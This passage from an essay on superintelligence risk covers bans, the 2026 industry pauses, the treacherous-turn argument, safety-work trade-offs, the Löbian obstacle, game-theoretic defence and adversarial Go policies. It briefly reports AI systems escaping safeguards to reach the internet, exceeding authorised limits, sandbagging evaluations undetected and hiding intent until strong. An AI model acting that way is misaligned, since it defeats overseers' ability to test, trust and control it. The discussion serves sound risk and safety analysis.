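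Risks also accumulate only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a safety method has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause disaster within a few years, and otherwise works permanently. The total risk stays at 20% over time, and people who have survived the first few years have good evidence that they are safe. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this in passing, writing that risks tend to accumulate if they are not perfectly correlated.

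Nobody knows how the risk from superintelligence would change over time. More capable systems would raise it, while better safety methods or an agreed limit on capability would lower it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He has an interest in saying this because he runs Anthropic, which builds increasingly capable AI systems, but he is right that people's choices affect the odds.

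Bans can fail too. One with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting 50 years but almost no chance of lasting a thousand. That would probably be long enough if researchers could solve alignment in 50 years, as MIRI thinks possible, but if alignment is impossible, the ban would almost certainly only delay the danger.

### Restraint with other technologies

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected examples of technologies that people have held back from. In the 1970s, biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules. Hardly anyone tries to produce genetically modified babies, although a country might gain a lot from healthier or cleverer citizens. Grace notes that countries have held back without an explicit agreement between them. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies,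 China sent him to prison.

Critics reply that AI offers much larger benefits, much sooner, than the technologies in Grace's examples. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argued in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that restraint fails when a technology gives its adopters a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage. Genetically modified babies take about twenty years to become useful workers, whereas an AI company can start selling a better system within weeks of finishing it. This is a good reason to discount several of Grace's examples.

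Weapons are a fairer test. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. That restraint is impressive, but it would not be enough for superintelligence, since one uncontrolled system could be fatal. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. It is easier in one respect, because developers can't easily hide their work as long as advanced AI needs large data centres, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like any other.

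Accidents sometimes lead people to limit or abandon a technology when arguments have failed to. Cappelen and colleagues mention the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended airship travel, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which held back nuclear power in America although nobody was hurt. They think AI accidents could lead to a ban if people clearly blame the AI and can't easily fix the fault. They add that safety work could delay a ban by preventing such accidents. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and governments still allow most of the machines that cause it. Restraint after an accident can also wear off. In 2023 and 2024, an American company started up two reactors that it had begun building long after Three Mile Island. Cappelen and colleagues concede that none of their examples has lasted close to a thousand years.

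### Pauses and refusals

In a 2024 interview quoted by Cappelen and colleagues, Amodei said that industries can act against their short-term profits in an emergency, but that AI did not yet present a "clear and present danger". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from technology, published its nonbinding *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. Over 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

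By the autumn of 2026 the AI companies themselves were calling for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, cooperation between industry and democratic governments to govern the pace of development, and coordination with China. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours that day.

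In September, OpenAI went beyond endorsing it and paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI called the pause a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

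The American government was less willing. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). He did sign an accord with AI companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

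On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel to his essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it to help build more capable ones. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer and to let the government halt any model too powerful to contain easily. Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made such laws more likely.

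OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, appeared the same day. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is close to Yampolskiy's conclusion, but OpenAI infers that people should limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to them, and raise the limits as safety improves. OpenAI adds that it would rather never build a superintelligence than build one in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its future.

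Competition does not make restraint impossible. OpenAI paused without knowing whether its rivals were following similar standards, and Anthropic delayed its next model before any law required it to. But neither company intends to stop. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Whether stopping or pausing is feasible depends partly on whether the heads of the leading companies, including Amodei, are willing to support it.

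The pauses have also been short, partly because of competition. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead falls behind if it pauses for longer than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have America resume, but only as fast as it must to avoid losing.

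Countries or companies that agree to hold back also need a way to check on one another. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when training was originally due to start or will see when it begins. It notes that a document for investors had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, before the company's shares went on sale. The objection is fair even if Anthropic is telling the truth, because a rival deciding whether to pause has to rely on the company's word. Hardware is easier to check than a training schedule, and Amodei supports a measure that would require closer tracking of Nvidia AI chips sent abroad.

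## Whether unpredictability makes planning pointless

A pause gives people time, but that time may seem useless to anyone who thinks nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will do. People have to decide beforehand whether to build one, how to test it and which safety work to pay for. Some philosophers have argued that good behaviour in tests would be no evidence of safety, or that safety work could make the eventual disaster worse.

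### When good behaviour proves nothing

*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compares people who warn about superintelligence with theologians who defend belief in God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only where some greater good required it. A deer that burns to death unseen in a forest fire seems to suffer for nothing. Many philosophers infer that it probably does, and that there is therefore probably no such God. "Sceptical theists" reply that people know too little about good and evil to draw this inference, because God may have reasons they cannot understand.

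Danaher finds a similar reply in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Critics had suggested keeping an AI in a sealed, simulated environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many tests. Bostrom answered that a hostile AI might take a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it was too strong for anyone to stop.

| | Argument about God | Argument about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A perfectly good God exists | A superintelligence could destroy humanity |
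| Objection | Some suffering seems pointless, so it probably is | An AI that passes many tests seems safe, so it probably is |
| Reply | God may have reasons that people can't grasp | The AI may have aims that people can't detect |
| Cost of the reply | Nobody knows when to prevent suffering | Nobody knows when to trust an AI |

Danaher illustrates the problem for theists by imagining someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. Nearly everyone would free the child, but a sceptical theist can't rule out that the child's suffering serves some greater good, and so seems to have no basis for acting. With AI, the problem is constant suspicion. An AI could also hide how clever it is, so a dangerous one might already exist. Danaher wonders whether IBM's Watson or Google's self-driving car might be waiting to act.

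He draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. Perhaps the treacherous turn is an absurd idea, like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow, and people should keep testing. Or perhaps Bostrom is right, in which case people should be more worried than he is, shut down all AI research and hope it isn't too late.

The mathematician Olle Häggström first thought it unfair to compare Bostrom with the theists, because they apply their scepticism to the present, while Bostrom describes a future in which a superintelligence exists. The suggestion that a deceptive AI might already exist undermined this reply, and Häggström admitted he didn't know what to make of the parallel.

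A better reply is that Bostrom explains why a hostile AI would behave well, whereas sceptical theists say that God's reasons are beyond us. The AI would behave well because people would otherwise switch it off. This is a prediction from a goal, and anyone who has bluffed at cards can follow it. It also suggests things to try, such as testing an AI before it is clever enough to think of deceiving anybody, though Bostrom fears that any such period would be short. Bad behaviour also remains evidence of danger, even if a treacherous turn is possible.

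Tests can therefore be informative up to a point. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe or hostile, a safe AI passes every test, and a hostile one has a one-in-five chance of failing each test. If the AI passes ten independent tests, the probability that it is hostile falls from 50% to about 10%. If every hostile AI always passed, the probability would stay at 50%. If one hostile AI in ten always passes, ten passes reduce the probability to 16%, and further tests can't reduce it below 9%. To lower it further, people need other kinds of evidence, such as an understanding of how the AI reaches its decisions.

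The suspicion also looks less absurd than it did in 2015. Watson was unlikely to be scheming, but GPT-6 Astra can deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected when researchers tell it to. Even the more alarming of Danaher's conclusions leaves people able to act. Someone who finds the child must either intervene or walk on, and if sceptical theism is right, both could be terrible for unknown reasons. Developers, by contrast, can decline to build the AI, and people understand the results of that choice much better than those of building it.

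### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety work may do harm. (Cappelen and Hawthorne also wrote *AI Survival Stories*, with Goldstein.) They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip but won't save her in the end. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall now would break a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her. The argument about AI has the same form:

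1. AI will fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.
5. So people shouldn't do safety work.

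The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't lead surgeons to use ever more dangerous ones.

The argument can also hold if AI is not certain to fail. Suppose that the harm from a failure doubles every year, so that a failure after two years does 4 units of harm and one after five years does 32. If safety work has an 80% chance of preventing failure permanently and otherwise postpones it from the second year to the fifth, the expected harm is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 units, compared with 4 without the work. Safety work reduces the expected harm only if its chance of permanent success is above 87.5%.

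Cappelen and colleagues argue against the hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They say that safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while doing damage takes no precision. They add that even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the danger would sometimes get ahead by chance. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain, because if the yearly risk falls fast enough, the total risk over all years stays below 100%.

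Planners may also hope to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures to do so, such as developing a drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they argue that such measures may make the time of the worst failure more variable, which can raise the expected harm. If the harm grows with the square of the number of years before the failure, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm. If failure is equally likely in year 1 or year 9, the average year is still 5, but the expected harm is (1 + 81)/2 = 41 units.

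The argument's main weakness is that it counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack worse, since that attack then kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. But it reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000, so it is obviously right. They answer that in the case of AI the later attacks may not be certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. If losing the village affects only the town's chances, and only deaths count, it would have to cut the probability of the town's destruction by about 7 percentage points to be worth it.

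Much therefore depends on how reliably a small accident prevents a larger one. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred examine a related proposal from *AI Survival Stories*, which is to use accidents to win support for a ban. They point out that companies may dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, that a huge one may come too late, and that a deceptive AI may cause no accidents until it is ready. They also doubt that it is permissible to let people be seriously harmed for such an uncertain benefit. They instead propose letting AI take jobs quickly enough to provoke a worldwide labour movement against it, which they admit is ethically dubious too.

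A LessWrong commenter objected that *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* overlooks the main safety measure people are arguing for, which is to pause or halt development. This seems right, because a pause is more like persuading the climber to stop at four feet than giving her chalk. The paper's argument is strongest against safety work that makes AI more useful and so encourages companies to build more powerful systems.

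This argument does not support the claim that planning is pointless. Its premises about how bad a failure would be and what safety work leads to are forecasts, so anyone who thinks that nobody can make such forecasts has to reject them. Accepting the premises gives a reason to choose a different plan.

### Expecting to lose

Yudkowsky has been very pessimistic but has still given advice about what to do. In a LessWrong essay on 1 April 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity. The date let readers take the essay as an April Fool's joke, but he has expressed much the same pessimism since.

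He measured dignity by humanity's odds of survival, which are the probability that it survives divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the odds from 1:999 to 2:999 therefore adds as much dignity as raising them from 1:1 to 2:1, although the first change raises the probability of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point and the second raises it by nearly 17 points.

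A project that is certain to raise the odds of winning also raises the probability, so people who seek dignity and people who hope to win have reason to do much the same work. Yudkowsky meant the change of aim to affect how they did it. He thought that people who can't bear to expect defeat tend to make one convenient assumption after another, until they are planning for a world that doesn't exist. A plan that depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. He also warned against desperate and unethical acts, which he expected to fail and to make cooperation harder.

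*AI Survival Stories* offers a more orderly way to plan while expecting to lose. As the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes it, a decision-maker starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then works through the ways humanity might be saved. Planning is pointless only if nothing people can do would change the odds, which is a much stronger claim than that the odds are bad.

### Safety margins and barriers

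In textbook decision theory, a planner lists the possible outcomes of each option and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An outcome missing from the list doesn't affect the choice, however terrible it is. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, argues that this method can't deal properly with catastrophes that nobody has foreseen. He recommends learning from engineers, who expect complicated systems to fail in ways they haven't thought of.

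One method engineers use is the safety factor, the load a structure can bear divided by the load they allow on it. If engineers calculate that a bridge can hold 100 tonnes, they might allow only 50 (a safety factor of 2) or 10 (a safety factor of 10). The margin helps whether the steel is weak, the lorries are heavier than declared, or the calculations are wrong.

Another method is to build several barriers, each sufficient by itself and all as different as possible, so that whatever breaks one won't break the rest. Jebari's example is a medieval fortress, where attackers who crossed the moat still had to climb high walls while soldiers poured boiling oil on them. If these defenses failed, the nobles might escape through a secret passage. His main proposal for humanity is a set of underground refuges with people always living in them.

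OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people is a kind of safety factor. Engineers can set a safety factor for a bridge because they can measure loads in tonnes and know from experience how large a margin bridges need, but nobody has a comparable scale for intelligence or any experience of superintelligences that failed.

The advice about barriers is easier to apply. Companies that use one AI to monitor another can choose a monitor with a different design and training, so that the two are less likely to share a flaw. They haven't always done this, as the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the Hugging Face attack shows. Jebari's methods also reduce performance, so a company in a race will be tempted to skip them.

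### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Jebari sees robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND, as closely related to these methods. Planners who use it start with a plan, test it by computer in a very large number of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then change the plan and test it again. They prefer a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, whereas planners usually try to agree on the most likely future and then choose the best plan for it.

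The table uses invented scores out of 100 for three ways of governing AI. Suppose that anything below 50 is unacceptable.

| Plan | Tests work, rivals comply | Tests work, rivals cheat | Tests fail, rivals comply | Tests fail, rivals cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests only | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Limit on capability only | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Tests and a limit | 80 | 70 | 50 | 30 |

Using tests and a limit together is acceptable in three of the four futures, though it is not the best plan in any of them. Each of the other plans is acceptable in only two. If rivals are as likely to cheat as to comply, the combination has the highest average score when the tests have between about a 29% and a 60% chance of working. Planners who disagree about the exact chance may therefore still agree on the plan. The combination fails if the tests fail and rivals cheat, so the planners might next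 add inspections to make cheating harder.

A computer can combine assumptions in millions of ways, but it won't produce a future that depends on something nobody put into the model. The method is therefore most helpful for the human side of the problem, such as rivals, laws and accidents, and less helpful for the options a superintelligence might discover.

### Policy aims without a forecast

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask what governments should want from a policy on superintelligence when people disagree about politics and ethics. They consider how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change the weight people give to each aim, without trying to settle the disagreements or predict particular events. For instance, if those circumstances should lead everyone to give economic equality more weight than they do now, people on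 the left and right can agree on the direction of the change even though they start from different weights. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point, because it gives a direction of change for each starting view.

One special circumstance is that the risk of destruction would not be very small, so almost everybody should give more weight to safety research and to caution among developers. Rivals may also neglect safety as they race, or superintelligence may make it easy to build a device that could destroy humanity. Both possibilities make international cooperation more important than usual. Bostrom and colleagues exclude changes that would benefit nobody if everybody made them, such as advising two hostile countries to attack each other sooner.

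People with different values may have reason to favour different policies. Those who care a lot about living for a very long time have reason to want superintelligence soon, because it might lead to medicine that stops ageing. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's distant future has more reason to accept a long delay for the sake of safety. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest it might be better to let one actor become powerful enough to stabilise the world in an emergency, though many people would consider such concentrated power a danger in itself.

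The approach still requires some predictions. Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence would do almost all human work and greatly speed up research, which a strict believer in the event horizon thesis would reject. But these coarse predictions about what such machines could do are enough to support several aims, without a forecast of what a particular machine will decide.

### Approving a successor

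Like human designers, an AI that designs a more intelligent AI won't be able to predict everything its successor will do. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a more intelligent agent, usually one's own successor, in a way that can justify trusting that agent without predicting its actions. Soares and Fallenstein list it as a research problem in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

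An obvious approach is to build a successor that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. Its designer needn't know which actions it will take, but does need to know that whatever it proves is true. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 gets in the way. Suppose that a system of logic could prove that everything it proves is true, and let P be any statement, such as "this reactor is safe". Then:

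1. Write a sentence S that means "if this system can prove S, then P is true". Logicians know how to write sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. If the system can prove S, it can also prove that it has a proof of S. Putting the two together gives a proof of P.
3. The system can go through step 2 itself, so it can prove "if S is provable, then P is provable".
4. The system can also prove that P is true if P is provable, because it trusts its own proofs. So it can prove "if S is provable, then P is true".
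5. But this is just S. The system has now proved S, and by step 2 it can prove P.

A system that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove that any reactor is safe, even one about to melt down. As *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains, an agent that relies on proof can fully trust only a successor whose system of reasoning is strictly weaker than its own. An AI could start with a system strong enough for a hundred generations, but each successor would have one fewer left, so this approach is poorly suited to building better and better minds.

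Some ways around the Löbian obstacle cause a new problem, which *A Simple Model of the Loebstacle* describes as endless procrastination. Suppose an AI must press a button once, on any day. Each day it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it never presses it. *Vingean Reflection* reports that researchers have found designs that avoid both problems, but does not present these designs as final. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent should trust its own logic without proving it reliable. A commenter replied that this produces a new, larger system that trusts the old one but still can't prove its own reliability.

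Unpredictability is probably a less serious obstacle than it sounds for people deciding whether to build a superintelligence. Like the theorems about halting, it rules out a complete guarantee, but real agents are unlikely to rely on proof alone. Patients trust surgeons without being able to predict every cut, because they know about the surgeons' training, their past operations and what happens to careless surgeons. But a first superintelligence would have no track record, and its good behaviour in tests might be deceptive.

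Developers might also be able to avoid part of the problem by keeping the highest level of the learning method fixed while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research on agents that build their own successors, preferred to study systems of this kind. The AI wouldn't have to approve a new version of that level, but people would still have to approve the original.

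## Planning against an opponent one cannot model

Once a hostile superintelligence exists, people can no longer protect themselves by declining to build it. They would have to plan against an opponent that chooses moves better than they do and that they may be unable to predict. Game theorists study simplified conflicts of this kind, and can sometimes prove how well a player will do without knowing anything about how the opponent thinks.

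### Learning to predict an opponent

People might hope to learn how such an opponent behaves by watching it. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that this can work when players repeat a game forever and revise their beliefs about one another's strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Their predictions eventually become accurate if their initial beliefs give the opponents' true strategies some weight, however little. Economists call this weight a "grain of truth".

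Suppose an attacker alternates between a harbour and an airfield, starting with the harbour. The defender is nearly sure that the attacker tosses a coin each time, and gives the true strategy a chance of one in a million. Each attack was certain under the true strategy and had a probability of 1/2 under the coin, so it doubles the odds in favour of the true strategy. After 20 attacks the defender thinks the two strategies are about equally likely, and after 30 the odds favour the true one by about 1,000 to 1. But if the defender had given the true strategy no chance at all, its odds would stay at zero after any number of attacks.

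The condition is hard to meet when both sides are learning. Suppose each player in a guessing game believes that the other tosses a biased coin and tries to work out the bias. Whatever the estimate, one reply will nearly always look slightly better, so a rational player chooses it with certainty. Neither player is then tossing a coin, so each has assigned no probability to the other's actual strategy. The economist John Nachbar argued that in games like this it is difficult to find plausible beliefs that avoid the problem.

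Foster and Young went further in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), showing that in some games no method of learning from the opponent's moves works. In their example, players A and B each choose heads or tails once a day. If the choices match, B buys A an ice cream (for two heads) or a milkshake (for two tails). If they differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of crisps, depending on who chose heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

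If A predicts that B will choose tails tomorrow, A will choose tails too. But if B is also a good predictor, B will foresee this and choose heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other predicts the right probabilities. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same. If B expects A to choose heads with probability 0.127, for instance, B's tastes have to satisfy

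0.127 × (buying an ice cream) + 0.873 × (eating crisps) = 0.127 × (drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a milkshake).

If tastes can take any value within a range, the probability that B's tastes satisfy this equation exactly is zero. This argument covers players who care only about the next round, and a longer proof covers players who plan ahead. In such games, at least one player's predictions will almost certainly be substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, however long the game continues.

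The theorem assumes that both players are perfectly rational, so it doesn't address differences in intelligence. It applies to contests in which each side gains by being unpredictable, and it doesn't specify which side will predict badly. Foster and Young point out that an observer may find regularities in the players' average behaviour, such as how often each chooses heads, even though the players can't predict each other.

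Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They constructed a class of strategies that includes everything a computer program can play, as well as the best replies of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from the class. Such players always have a grain of truth. In a repeated game whose rules they know, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain much by changing only their own strategy. The construction uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which can make two options exactly equal in value, so Foster and Young's argument fails. A computer can approximate the oracle increasingly closely, but cannot compute how close the approximation is. An earlier version, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), covers environments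 that contain other agents "of equal power", whereas a superintelligence would be more powerful than people.

Time is a more practical obstacle. In *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, Sandroni and Werlang (1995) observe that Kalai and Lehrer's condition is quite mild when the game has a fixed number of rounds, and demanding only when it goes on forever. But a short game may end before anyone has learned much, and if a superintelligence could win with its first move, people would have no earlier moves to learn from.

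### Guarantees that need no model

A player who can't predict the opponent may still be safe. When two people play matching pennies for a dollar, either can choose heads or tails by tossing the coin and break even on average, however clever the other is. This is worst-case planning, which means choosing the plan whose worst outcome, over everything the opponent might do, is least bad.

Suppose a defender owns two sites, worth 1 and 3, and can guard only one. The attacker picks a site and takes it unless it is guarded. If the defender always guards the more valuable site, the attacker can take the other every time, and the defender loses 1 each time. The defender does better by choosing at random each day, guarding the less valuable site with probability 1/4 and the more valuable one with probability 3/4.

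| Attacker's target | Worth | Chance that it is unguarded | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller site | 1 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Larger site | 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |

The expected loss is 0.75 whatever the attacker does, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing cleverly. No other plan has a better worst case, because guarding either site more often leaves the other more exposed. The defender needs to know the sites and their values, but nothing about the attacker's goals, beliefs or intelligence.

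The guarantee depends on secrecy. If the attacker could read the guard's orders each morning, it would always take the unguarded site, and the expected loss would double to 1.5. The defender would then do better to guard the larger site every day and accept a loss of 1. A superintelligence might well be able to break into the computer that draws the random numbers. If people made the choices themselves, the superintelligence might find patterns, since people who try to be random tend to switch too often.

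If there is a third site, worth 10, that the defender doesn't know exists, an attacker who knows about it will take it, and the loss is 10 instead of 0.75. The defender's arithmetic was right, but it covered only attacks on the two known sites. A defender who knew about the third site could guard it with probability 10/13, guard the site worth 3 with probability 3/13, and leave the smallest site unguarded. This would limit the expected loss to about 2.3. Most of the damage therefore comes from the defender's ignorance of the third site, rather than the attacker's skill in choosing among known targets.

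Strong cognitive uncontainability limits worst-case planning. Planners can only account for the worst case they have thought of, and a superintelligence may have options that people wouldn't recognise as dangerous even if they saw them.

A defender who suspects that a site is missing from their list can't guard it, but can allow for the possible loss. With a 5% chance that the attacker knows of an unlisted site worth 10, the expected loss is at most 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 10, or about 1.2. This estimate is based on guesses, so it isn't a guarantee. But it suggests that it might help to look for missing sites, or to divide valuable things up so that no single site is worth 10. Safety margins and independent barriers would also help.

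A controller may be able to manage a system well enough without a model of it. The good regulator theorem in control theory is often taken to show that good control requires a model, but Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the theorem concerns only the best possible regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being the best. They also list the law of requisite variety, under which a controller can counter only as much variety as its own responses have. This law is less encouraging, because a superintelligence may have far more ways to attack than people have ways to respond.

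### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The simple form of worst-case planning described above ignores evidence. The defender would keep guarding the two sites in the same proportions even if the attacker had struck the larger one every third day for a year. A Bayesian would use this evidence, but might have no hypothesis that matched what the attacker did on the other days. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is meant to combine the strengths of both methods.

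An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. The true hypothesis about the world may be too complicated for the agent to hold, especially if the world contains a cleverer agent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a partial description of the world, represented by the set of all probability distributions consistent with it. The agent works out how well each plan would do under the worst distribution in each hypothesis's set. It then averages these worst cases, weighted by how plausible it finds each hypothesis, and chooses the plan with the highest average.

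In the guarding example, one partial hypothesis is "the attacker strikes the larger site every third day and may do anything on the others". If it is true, the defender can guard the larger site on those days and lose nothing. On the other days the defender goes back to the random plan and expects to lose at most 0.75, so the average expected loss is at most 0.5 a day. This limit holds even if the attacker spends the other days following a scheme that the defender could never have imagined.

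Revising such hypotheses is harder than applying Bayes' rule, because new evidence can change which distribution is the worst. An agent that ignored this might abandon a plan it had been right to adopt. Kosoy and Appel's method prevents this by tracking what the agent would have gained or lost if events had gone differently.

The theory weakens the requirement that the truth be among the agent's hypotheses, but doesn't remove it. The truth still has to fit at least one partial description. If "anything" means an attack on one of the two known sites, an attack on the third site doesn't fit. The defender could widen the hypothesis to include every conceivable disaster, but then the worst case would be total loss under every plan, and the theory would give no reason to prefer one plan to another. Guarantees about learning also generally require that the agent can recover from mistakes it makes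 while learning, which people might not be able to do in a war with a superintelligence.

### How far a head start offsets skill

The less intelligent side may have other advantages, such as more resources or more time. Chess and Go players can measure how much these advantages are worth, because both games have good measures of skill and well-defined handicaps.

Chess players use the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which rates players by their past results. If players A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the expected score of A is

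*E* = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%. With an 800-point gap this falls to 1/101, or about 1%, and with a 1,200-point gap to about 0.1%. These figures are for games in which both sides start with the same pieces.

In chess, a large enough material advantage outweighs superhuman skill, and the amount needed depends on how good the weaker player is. Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, has versions trained to start without a knight, a rook or a queen. The version without a knight has beaten grandmasters in fast games, although a grandmaster with an extra knight would normally beat another grandmaster easily. Leela can beat many club players even without its queen, but a grandmaster with an extra queen should usually beat it.

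A match in July 2026 tested this in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, the strongest Go program, two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points. Some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones, and many experts had thought even one win for Shin would be a success.

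Shin lost the first game. According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, KataGo's second move was one that human players seldom make. Shin thought it might have been a mistake worth about a point, but it made a month of his preparation "useless". In the second game, the players followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*). The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that Shin chose this opening to leave KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, and won the third game by 11.5.

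Shin said he still wasn't confident that he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones. Three games are weak evidence, since a player with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 16% of the time. The conditions also favoured him. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and had to stop calculating while he was thinking. Shin also noticed that KataGo didn't take desperate risks when it was behind. It had learned mainly by playing against itself, and a program trained to exploit human mistakes might have been harder for him to beat.

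### Beating superhuman programs with bad Go

Other opponents have beaten KataGo without a head start and without playing well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their first version tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (choosing moves without looking ahead), and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then changed KataGo to pass only when passing couldn't affect the result, and the trick failed in all 1,000 test games.

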